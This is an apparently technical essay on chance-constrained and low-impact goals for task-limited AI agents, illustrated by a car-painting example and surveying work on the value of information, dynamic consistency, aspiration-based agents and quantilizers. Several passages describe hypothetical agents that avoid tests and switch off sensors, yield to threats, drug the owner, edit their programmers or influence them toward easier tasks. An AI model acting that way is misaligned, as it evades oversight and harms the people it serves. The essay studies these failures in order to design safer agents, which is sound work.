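Operations researchers came across the problem in 1974, when R. A. Blau published *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*. Decision analysts distinguish the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) from the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which comes from an imperfect source such as a small sample. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, EVSI is never negative and EVPI is at least as large. Blau gave a chance-constrained problem in which 0 > EVSI > EVPI, so the decision maker was worse off with sample information and even worse off with perfect information.

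The rusty car example gives the same order. Suppose an inspection detects rust only half the time and never gives a false alarm. It finds rust on 2.5% of cars, and the agent strips those. When it finds none, the paint is sound with probability 0.95/0.975 ≈ 0.974, so the low-impact plan still meets the threshold. The expected impact is 0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 10 = 1.225, so this inspection has a value of −0.225, compared with −0.45 for the perfect one.

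Charnes and Cooper replied in 1975 with *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They divided the dilemma into two parts, the reversed order and the negative values. They also complained that Blau had only hinted at how chance constraints relate to the differences between Bayesian and classical statistics.

Jagannathan returned to the question in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985). Planners in these models usually know all the probabilities, but Jagannathan's planner knows only the general form of the distributions and can observe a random sample before deciding. Adding a utility function removed the negative values, but LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that this also changed the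 problem.

In the rusty car example, maximizing λP − I stops information from being harmful because it gives the agent a different goal. Suppose λ = 100. Without an inspection, the agent uses the low-impact plan and scores 95 − 1 = 94. With one, it strips the rusty cars and scores 100 − 1.45 = 98.55. It acts exactly like the agent that reapplies the threshold, but it values the inspection at 4.55 instead of −0.45 because it counts the extra five percentage points of success as worth 5 units.

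LaValle also claimed that Jagannathan's utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments, which would have invalidated the results on chance constraints. In *Response*, Jagannathan gave a counterexample and argued that LaValle had relied on an incorrectly stated result. Nau reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, using one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. For the painting agent, it doesn't matter who was right about linearity, because no utility function on outcomes ranks policies as the constrained goal does. LaValle's main objection therefore applies to any attempt to replace the goal with such a function.

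Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) criticized chance-constrained programming more broadly in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*. They compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, where the planner can correct a bad outcome later at a known cost. They concluded that planners lose much practical usefulness by using chance constraints instead of recourse, and called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". A reply, *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, argued that their very simple, artificial example was in error.

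Even if that example is flawed, the comparison with recourse shows a gap in the agent's goal. A recourse model would include a penalty for leaving a car unpainted, so an agent that found rust could work out whether painting the car was worth 10 units of impact. The chance-constrained goal has no such penalty, since it specifies how often the agent must succeed but not how much any particular success is worth.

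### Haviv's example

In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches (*Bellman's principle*), so an agent gains nothing by revising it. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that this principle can fail when a constraint applies to expected frequencies.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyze Haviv's example. A process starts in state x and must spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability 1/2 it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent chooses between two actions:

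- Action a leads to a region that pays $10 per step and has few bad states.
- Action b leads to a region that pays $20 per step, where the process spends 10% of its time in bad states.

Choosing b would bring the average to (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the agent has to plan to choose a. But an agent that started at y could choose b, because 10% is within the limit. When the first agent reaches y, it also knows it has avoided the worst region, so it would choose b if it applied the limit again.

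Chong and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the original policy is still optimal at y if the limit there is adjusted for what could have happened elsewhere. In Haviv's example, the adjusted limit is 5%, since the average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%. For the rusty car, the adjusted success threshold is 0, because the sound cars already provide the whole 0.95.

The adjustment can make a limit much looser. In another of their examples, a person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. Without a lottery win, they can't afford a yacht, because buying one would leave them broke 40% of the time, so they save and stay below the limit. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy after a win is to squander the money, because what the person does in such an unlikely case hardly affects the average. Rust is also rare enough that the painting agent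 can give up on rusty cars and still meet its threshold.

Chong and colleagues quote Alexander Shapiro's definition of *time consistency*, under which decisions shouldn't depend on scenarios the agent already knows can't happen. The agent that does nothing about rust fails this test. It leaves the car alone because it would have succeeded if the car had been sound, although it knows the car isn't.

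### Why a price is consistent and a threshold isn't

Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, identify the mathematical source of the problem. *Dynamic programming* solves a decision problem backward, by finding the best action at the last step and using the result to choose the action before it. Wang and Gros minimize expected cost plus a penalty ζ(P) that depends on the probability of success. They show that ordinary dynamic programming works if

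ζ(average of P after the news) = average of ζ(P after the news).

This holds if the penalty is a straight-line function of P, and they suggest that it may hold only then.

A threshold amounts to a penalty that is zero if the success probability is at least p and infinite if it is lower. The policy of giving up if there is rust has a success probability of 1 when the agent finds no rust and 0 when it finds some. The average is 0.95, so there is no penalty before the agent checks for rust. But the average of the two penalties after it checks is infinite, because the agent misses the threshold whenever it finds rust.

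The capped sum min(P, 0.95) − εI has a milder version of the same defect. With ε = 0.005, each unit of shortfall counts as much as 200 units of impact. The policy has no shortfall in advance, but once the agent finds rust, doing nothing has a shortfall of 0.95, which counts as much as 190 units of impact. If the agent then applies its score again, it strips the car, because that adds only 10 units of impact.

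Giving success a fixed weight λ avoids the defect because the score is then linear in P. An agent with λ = 5 uses the low-impact plan if it knows nothing about the paint. If it finds rust, it does nothing, because stripping the car would score 5 − 10 = −5. It therefore follows the policy that was best in advance and never has a reason to revise it. Chong and colleagues prove a similar general result. The multiplier that supports the optimal policy at the start also satisfies Bellman's equation at every state the policy reaches, and only the limit has to change.

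The right value of λ still depends on which options are available. Once an inspection is available, any λ between 1 and 10 gives the advance policy for the rusty car, but at λ = 100 the agent strips every rusty car.

### Carrying the allowance forward

A designer can keep the threshold and still make replanning harmless by having the agent remember how much failure it may still risk. The painting agent starts with an allowance of 0.05. After the inspection, it gets a new allowance that depends on the result, and the new allowances must average 0.05. The best division gives 0 to sound cars and 1 to rusty ones:

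0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

An agent that finds rust is then allowed to fail with probability 1. Doing nothing is now the best policy under that allowance, so the agent makes the same decision if it plans again. McMahan's approximation algorithm tracks the allowance this way.

Applying the threshold again is the same as giving every car an allowance of 0.05. This also averages 0.05, but it wastes allowance on sound cars, where success takes little impact. If the agent can randomize, each percentage point of allowance moved from rusty cars to sound ones raises the expected impact by about 0.086, so moving five points accounts for the whole difference between 0.95 and 1.38.

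Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, propose a more general remedy. They consider a planner who controls a changing quantity and must satisfy a condition on its final value with a given probability. If the planner restates the problem at each date with the same probability limit, an approach they call naive, the earlier plans are generally no longer optimal.

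They restore consistency by letting each decision depend on the whole probability distribution of the quantity as well as its current value. In the painting example, an agent that finds rust would also consider that its policy covered sound cars with probability 0.95. This works in theory, but describing a distribution over a continuous quantity takes infinitely many numbers, so they concede that their equation is intractable in practice. Wang and Gros also find an exact solution by adding a function to the state, which makes their problem much harder to solve too. An allowance is easier to handle because it is a single number for each constraint.

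Variables can also be added to the state to make the problem easier to compute. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds two for a system that must stay within its limits throughout. One records the past, and the other equals 1 only at the first violation, so the chance constraint becomes a limit on an expected total. But limits on expected totals are also inconsistent over time, as Carpentier and colleagues point out. The agent can't work out from a record of past violations how much risk of future failure it is still allowed.

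An allowance also needs a definite starting time. An agent that gets its order just before the inspection leaves a rusty car alone, but one that gets the same order just after must strip it. The designer could start the allowance when the user gives the order. If the user then sees the rust and repeats the order, the allowance goes back from 1 to 0.05 and the agent strips the car. This lets the user insist, but an accidental restart could also change the agent's plan.

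### Imposing the threshold in every state

A designer who doesn't want the agent to give up after bad news can require it from the outset to meet the threshold whatever it learns. Gan and Mandal limit future cost after every history in this way. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) uses a "uniform-feasibility" constraint and derives a dynamic-programming equation that holds for a constrained problem and its subproblems.

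The painting agent would then plan from the beginning to strip rusty cars, so it would have no reason to change its mind later. This removes the inconsistency, but the agent would still prefer to avoid an inspection, because its expected impact is 1 without one and 1.45 with one.

Applying a threshold each time the agent learns something is different from applying one to each step of a job. Wang and Gros warn that acceptable risks at each step can add up to a poor chance of completing the whole mission. If a job has five independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.95, the probability that all five succeed is only about 0.77.

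Haviv proposes a *sample-path* constraint, which every run must satisfy with probability one. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) recasts a problem of this type as a standard MDP, which ordinary dynamic programming can solve. Under a sample-path constraint, the lottery winner could no longer squander the money, because unlucky runs couldn't offset lucky ones. But no policy satisfies this constraint in Haviv's own example, because half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does.

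Chong and colleagues respond that constraints should apply only to the consequences of decisions. In Haviv's example, they would impose the limit on the regions that follow actions a and b, but not on the region the process enters by chance. The agent would then choose b, as Haviv thought it should. Under this rule, the painting agent has to strip a rusty car, because the higher-impact plan would succeed and the agent can choose it. It could give up only if no plan worked on rust. Their principle therefore supports the version of the goal under which information can be harmful.

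### Can someone exploit the agent?

An agent that reapplies its threshold after learning something new can do worse in two ways, depending on whether it has foresight. Without foresight, it expects to do nothing about rust, so it would accept up to 0.05 units of extra impact to get an inspection. If it then finds rust, it strips the car. Its expected impact can reach 1.5, which is 50% more than without the inspection.

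An agent with foresight has a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose someone who knows the condition of the car threatens to reveal it unless the agent does a favor that has an impact of 0.4. The agent agrees, because its total impact is then 1.4, compared with 1.45 if it learns the condition. It could have had the same success probability with an impact of only 0.95 by listening and doing nothing about rust. The person can also repeat the threat after the favor, so an agent that doesn't foresee a series of demands might give in repeatedly.

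Even if nobody threatens it, the agent has a reason to avoid tests, ignore reports and switch off sensors whenever bad news would oblige it to do more. Designers of limited agents usually want the opposite, since an agent that avoids information is harder to supervise.

A resolute agent, which carries out the policy it chose in advance, can't lose in these ways. It would accept up to 0.05 units of impact to get the information that the other person threatens to reveal. After finding rust, it leaves the car alone, even though the high-impact plan is available and certain to work.

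Opponents of resolute choice would ask why an agent facing a rusty car should take into account the sound cars it might have met instead. An agent with many cars does meet sound ones. Out of 1,000 cars, a resolute agent paints about 950 and causes about 950 units of impact. An agent that applies the threshold to each car after inspecting it paints all 1,000 and causes about 1,450 units, 500 of them from the extra 50 cars. With only one car, the case for resoluteness rests on the agent's expectations before the inspection. A designer who accepts that case has to prevent the agent from resetting its own threshold and decide whether an owner with a rusty car should be able to reset it.

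## Does the constrained goal keep the modesty that was intended?

Designers of limited agents wanted them to paint the car, disturb little else and then stop. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an agent can fully achieve with limited effort, in a limited region of the world and within a limited time. The rule "carry out a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.95" appears to fit this definition, because the agent gains nothing from more effort once it has found such a policy.

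With the four plans and p = 0.95, the constrained agent is about as modest as intended. But this depends on choosing p sensibly and on having an impact measure that still works when an agent tries hard to lower the measured impact.

### When no policy reaches the threshold

Suppose the designer sets p to 0.9995, and the menu gains a plan E with a success probability of 0.9991 and an expected impact of 1,000,000. No plan or mixture of plans reaches the threshold, so the capped lexicographic goal ranks them by success probability and puts E first. The agent accepts 999,895 more units of expected impact than C would cause, in return for one extra success in 10,000 attempts.

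Some planners are designed to use this rule when no policy is certain to succeed. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* studies the Min-Cost given Max-Prob criterion, which selects the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with the highest success probability. The capped goal turns into this criterion whenever no policy can reach success probability p, so the agent puts success ahead of low impact on the hardest tasks.

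The chance-constrained goal has no answer at all here, so the designer has to add a fallback, and the choice matters a great deal.

| Fallback when no policy reaches 0.9995 | Success probability | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Get as close to p as possible (plan E) | 0.9991 | 1,000,000 |
| Use a reserve threshold of 0.95 (the mixture M) | 0.95 | 7 |
| Reach 95% of the highest attainable probability | 0.949 | 6.9 |
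| Maximize λP − I with λ = 1,000 (plan B) | 0.98 | 10 |

Doing nothing makes the agent's behavior change abruptly as the threshold rises, even though it looks like the most cautious choice. At p = 0.9991, plan E just reaches the threshold, so the agent must use it, with an impact of a million units. At p = 0.9992, the agent does nothing and has zero impact. This suggests that the restraint at 0.9995 was luck. Doing nothing can also be a poor choice halfway through a job, for example after the agent has stripped a car to the metal.

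The agent could ask its user instead. *Low impact* suggests that a good impact measure could help an agent decide which features of a plan to raise with its operators, largest first, even if nobody can write a safe instruction to minimize impact. Steinmetz, Thiebaux and colleagues (2024) work on a related problem. They take a framework in which planners explain the trade-offs that users' wishes require, and extend it to uncertain environments. The painting agent could report that 0.98 takes 10 units of impact, 0.999 takes 105 and 0.9991 takes a million. A user who had typed 0.9995 without much thought would probably settle for B or C.

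Asking carries its own risk if the agent plans across several tasks. *Low impact* points out that such an agent may have an incentive to influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks.

### How much impact a threshold requires

Neither goal caps impact, so a threshold that some policy can reach can be worse than one that no policy can reach. When E is available, the minimum impact needed to reach a success probability of p rises as follows. The last column gives the multiplier λ*, the extra impact per unit of extra success probability.

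| Threshold p | Least expected impact | λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 100 to 5,000 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 5,000 |
| 0.999 | 105 | 5,000 to 10 billion |
| 0.9991 | 1,000,000 | 10 billion or more |
| 0.9995 | no policy | no finite value |

Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.99 multiplies the required impact by six, though the two may look like much the same standard to someone setting the threshold. If the agent can't randomize, a threshold even slightly above 0.98 requires C, which has an impact of 105. At p = 0.981, a mixture of B and C would need an impact of only 15.

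The designer can use the multiplier as a warning of this. For example, the agent could stop and report whenever λ* exceeds 1,000, which for this menu means any p above 0.98. The warning needs only a rough value of λ*, which many methods for solving the constrained problem compute anyway, whereas λ as a weight in a utility function had to be exactly right and still didn't select the best mixture. If no policy reaches p, a learning agent that raises λ after every shortfall will keep raising it without limit, which is also a clear signal.

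A limit on λ* also limits the total impact. When the agent can mix plans, each further unit of success probability takes at least as much impact as the one before. If doing nothing has no impact, then

I* ≤ λ*p,

where I* is the least impact that reaches p. A designer who rejects every threshold with λ* above 1,000 therefore never gets an expected impact above 1,000. This is a loose bound (at p = 0.95 it gives 95, compared with an actual impact of 7), but it holds for every menu, including ones the designer hasn't foreseen.

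### Aiming at exactly p

Both goals give no value to a success probability above p, so the agent will accept a lower probability, down to p, for any reduction in impact, however small. *α-MCMP* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) proves a result of this kind for relative thresholds. Whenever a policy exceeds the threshold, the planner can follow it part of the time and give up the rest of the time without raising the expected cost, so requiring at least the threshold gives the same minimum cost as requiring exactly the threshold.

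At p = 0.95, this seems like restraint. Switching from M to B would paint three more cars in 100, but each extra car would add 100 units of impact. At p = 0.85, the agent uses A about 94% of the time and otherwise does nothing, with an expected impact of 1.89. Few owners would consider it modest to leave about one car in 18 untouched to save an average of 0.11 units of impact per car, when painting each of those cars would add only 2 units.

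λ* again differs between the two cases, at 100 in the first and 2.2 in the second. If a painted car is worth more to the owner than λ* units of impact, the agent is failing on jobs that the owner would want done. A very low λ* therefore suggests that p is too low, and a very high one that p is too high.

A designer could also give success above the threshold a small value, for example by having the agent minimize I − 10P among policies that reach p. At p = 0.95 the agent would still choose M, because raising P further adds 100 units of impact per unit of P. At p = 0.85 it would use A every time. This again gives the agent a reason to seek certainty, but only when raising P adds fewer than 10 units of impact per unit of P.

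Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, trace a similar fault to averaging cost over all runs. In their example, a safe route always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky route reaches it 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails early at a cost of 5 plus a penalty of 10. The risky route's average cost is

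0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19,

so the planner prefers it, although it fails more often and is more expensive when it works. A floor on success limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because the planner still benefits from cheap failures as long as it stays above the floor.

Their remedy is to keep the floor and minimize the average cost of successful runs only. They have firefighting drones in mind, where flight time doesn't matter if the drone crashes. Under this rule, the painting agent would gain nothing by leaving cars untouched. But side effects matter whether or not the task succeeds. Suppose a plan works 95% of the time with an impact of 1, and otherwise burns down the garage with an impact of 1,000. Its average impact is 1 over successful runs but about 51 over all runs. Impact should therefore be averaged over all runs, even though this sometimes rewards giving up.

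### A floor on success or a cap on impact

The designer could instead have the agent maximize the probability of success among policies with an expected impact of at most R, as Turner's constrained agent does. With the four plans and R = 7, this agent chooses the same mixture as the agent with p = 0.95, but the two can choose differently when the available plans change.

| Available plans | Floor: P at least 0.95 | Cap: I at most 7 |
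|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | P = 0.95, I = 7 | P = 0.95, I = 7 |
| A and C | P = 0.95, I ≈ 54 | P ≈ 0.905, I = 7 |
| A, B, C and a new plan (0.999, 7) | P = 0.95, I ≈ 4.5 | P = 0.999, I = 7 |

With a floor on the probability of success, any change in the available plans affects the agent's impact. Losing plan B makes the agent disturb the world nearly eight times as much, and gaining a better plan makes it disturb the world less without raising the owner's chance of a pink car. The same changes would affect the success rate if the goal capped impact instead.

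If the main worry is that an agent might do enormous damage for a trivial task, the cap is safer. Its worst result is that the car goes unpainted, whereas the floor allows as much damage as the task needs. The floor makes more sense when failing at the task is dangerous, such as when shutting down a reactor.

The cap also has weaknesses. It applies to an average, so without B the agent still uses C about one time in 20, with an impact 15 times the cap. If the only plan had an impact of 700, the agent would carry it out 1% of the time. To prevent this, the designer would have to require every plan the agent may use to stay within the cap, which would leave only A when B is missing. The designer also has to choose R in units of impact, which are much less intuitive than a probability. Finally, no level of success is good enough for the agent, so with R = 105 it chooses C, just as an ordinary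 maximizer would.

A designer can impose both limits, say P of at least 0.95 and I of at most 20. If B disappears, no policy satisfies both, and the agent must use a fallback instead of silently accepting 54 units of impact. But when many policies satisfy both limits, the agent still needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Choosing within a set of acceptable results

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents for this situation in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user specifies an *aspiration set*, a convex region of acceptable expected results, and the agent must bring its own expected results into that region. In one case, the user sets a minimum probability for each desirable event and a maximum for each undesirable one. The limits on P and I have the same form, although I is an expected amount, not a probability.

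The agent meets its target by mixing. With a single quantity, it works roughly as follows.

1. For every state and action, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve.
2. It picks an action by any rule its designer likes.
3. If that action would lead to too low or too high a total, the agent also picks one that errs in the other direction. It randomizes between them so that the average is acceptable, giving its first choice as much probability as it can.
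4. When it sees the result, it works out a new target for the state it has reached, so that the targets for all possible results average out to the original one.

Suppose the target is a success probability of exactly 0.95. If the agent first picks A, it can balance A with B, which gives M and an impact of 7, or with C, which gives an impact of 54. It could also balance C with doing nothing, for an impact of about 100. All three mixtures hit the target. Mixing alone therefore doesn't keep impact low, so the designer has to include impact in the aspiration set or in the rule for picking actions.

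With several quantities, the agent uses a few reference policies to guide its choices. For P and I it needs three deterministic policies, whose expected results form a triangle that overlaps the aspiration set. Dima and colleagues prove that suitable reference policies exist whenever the set is feasible. They don't prove a limit on how long the search takes, but in their experiments the number of attempts grew in proportion to the number of quantities. After the search, preparation time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions, so the method is practical for problems with too many policies to list.

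If the aspiration is P ≥ 0.95 and I ≤ 20, the agent can use B every time. It has no reason to mix in A to reduce impact by three units, or to look for a plan that reduces it by a fraction of a unit. This gives the agent a point at which to stop reducing impact, which Arbital says designers want.

Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any safety score, even within the aspiration set. They suggest choosing actions at random, with probabilities that fall as the score rises. Suppose the agent chose among B, C and the earlier plan D (success probability 0.96, impact 9) with probabilities proportional to exp(−0.1 × I). It would pick D about 52% of the time, B about 47% and C about once in 28,000 choices. A strict minimizer would always pick D, although its impact is only one unit below B's, a difference that may well be smaller than the error in the impact measure.

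They also propose scores that don't require anyone to say which changes are bad. One measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its current position. Another measures how far its behavior departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar work.

How targets pass from step to step also affects what the agent does after bad news. An agent with a single exact target sets each new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest achievable totals. In the rusty car example, this agent still aims for 0.95 after finding rust, so it doesn't abandon the car as the resolute constrained agent does. As a result, it has more impact on average.

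These guarantees hold only for aspirations that some policy can fulfill, so an agent asked for 0.9995 needs a fallback here as well.

### Trying hard to have no effect

The threshold on success gave the task of painting the car an end point. Minimizing impact removes it, since there may always be a more elaborate policy with slightly lower expected impact. Arbital warns that the pressure to keep searching for such policies would tend to break an impact measure with even a subtle flaw. *Low impact* describes what could go wrong when the constrained goal is applied to a different task and an agent must "minimize impact subject to the constraint of curing cancer". The page assumes that impact is measured by comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

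- *Offsetting*: fewer people die once the agent has cured cancer, and this counts as a change. The agent could cancel it by keeping the annual number of deaths constant in some other way.
- *Stasis*: the agent could edit its programmers so that they behave as if it had never acted, or spread across galaxies to hold everything else in its expected state.
- *Chaos*: any action eventually changes the weather everywhere. If the measure counts such changes, the agent may as well cause whatever weather suits it.

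The painted car example can illustrate offsetting. Suppose 6 of B's 10 units of impact come from the owner noticing the new color and telling the neighbors. A version of B that also drugs the owner to prevent this might score only 4. It still reaches 0.95, so the constrained agent prefers it to B. An agent that only has to keep impact below 20 could also choose it, but has no particular reason to.

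Chaos can make the constrained agent seek certainty again. Suppose the impact measure gives the same maximum impact to every plan except doing nothing. The agent then minimizes its expected impact by acting as rarely as possible, which requires the most reliable plan, E. It carries out E about 95.1% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If it can't randomize, it is indifferent among B, C and E.

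After reaching p, the constrained agent could also spend all its effort on making vast but extremely unlikely impacts slightly less likely, because a one-in-a-billion chance of an impact of 10¹² adds 1,000 units to the expected total. *Low impact* mentions a proposed penalty that would have caused the same behavior, because it was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero.

An agent could also build a backup that would paint the car pink if the agent didn't. Painting the car then changes almost nothing compared with inaction, because the car would have turned pink anyway. *Low impact* credits Armstrong with noticing a version of this problem, in which two agents with the same task each count their own impact as almost zero.

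None of these failures comes from restating the goal as a constraint, since the capped lexicographic goal minimizes the same measure just as hard.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* avoids the problem by not using an impact measure. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, describes an agent that starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, then selects at random from the top part of the distribution.

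Suppose a human painter would do nothing 10% of the time, use A 60% of the time, B 29.9% and C 0.1%. If utility is success probability, a quantilizer that selects from the top 48% of this distribution uses A, B and C with probabilities of about 37.5%, 62.3% and 0.2%. It succeeds with probability 0.95 and has an expected impact of 7.2. This is almost the same as M, although the quantilizer doesn't take impact into account.

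No action becomes more than 1/0.48 ≈ 2.1 times as likely as it was for the painter. The expected amount of any harm is therefore at most 2.1 times the painter's, even if nobody thought to measure that harm. In general, an agent that selects from the top fraction q of a distribution causes at most 1/q times that distribution's expected harm, and Taylor proves that this strategy, called quantilizing, is the best one with such a guarantee.

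*When to use quantilization* explains that varying q traces the best trade-offs between stated utility and the guaranteed limit on harm. A designer could choose the largest q at which the agent reaches p. This is another constrained problem with a floor on success, but the agent minimizes the factor 1/q instead of measured impact. A very large factor is also a sign that the threshold is too high. The factor is about 2.1 for p = 0.95, but 526 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. The quantilizer never uses E if the painter never would.

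Quantilizers can also avoid an old objection to satisficers, that they might meet their threshold by building a maximizer. As MIRI explains, a quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. For a constrained agent, avoiding it depends on having an impact measure that includes the effects of the maximizer's later actions.

According to MIRI's summary, the guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution and is of little use if ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results. Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. If the painting agent quantilizes separately for each of ten cars, a particular sequence of choices can become about 1,500 times as likely as it was for the painter, which matters if some harm arises only from the combination. According to Arbital, a quantilizer would also probably fall short of good long-run outcomes if they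 are very improbable to begin with. A painter's habits are a reasonable starting point for painting a car, but ordinary actions almost never cure cancer, so q would have to be tiny and 1/q enormous for that goal.
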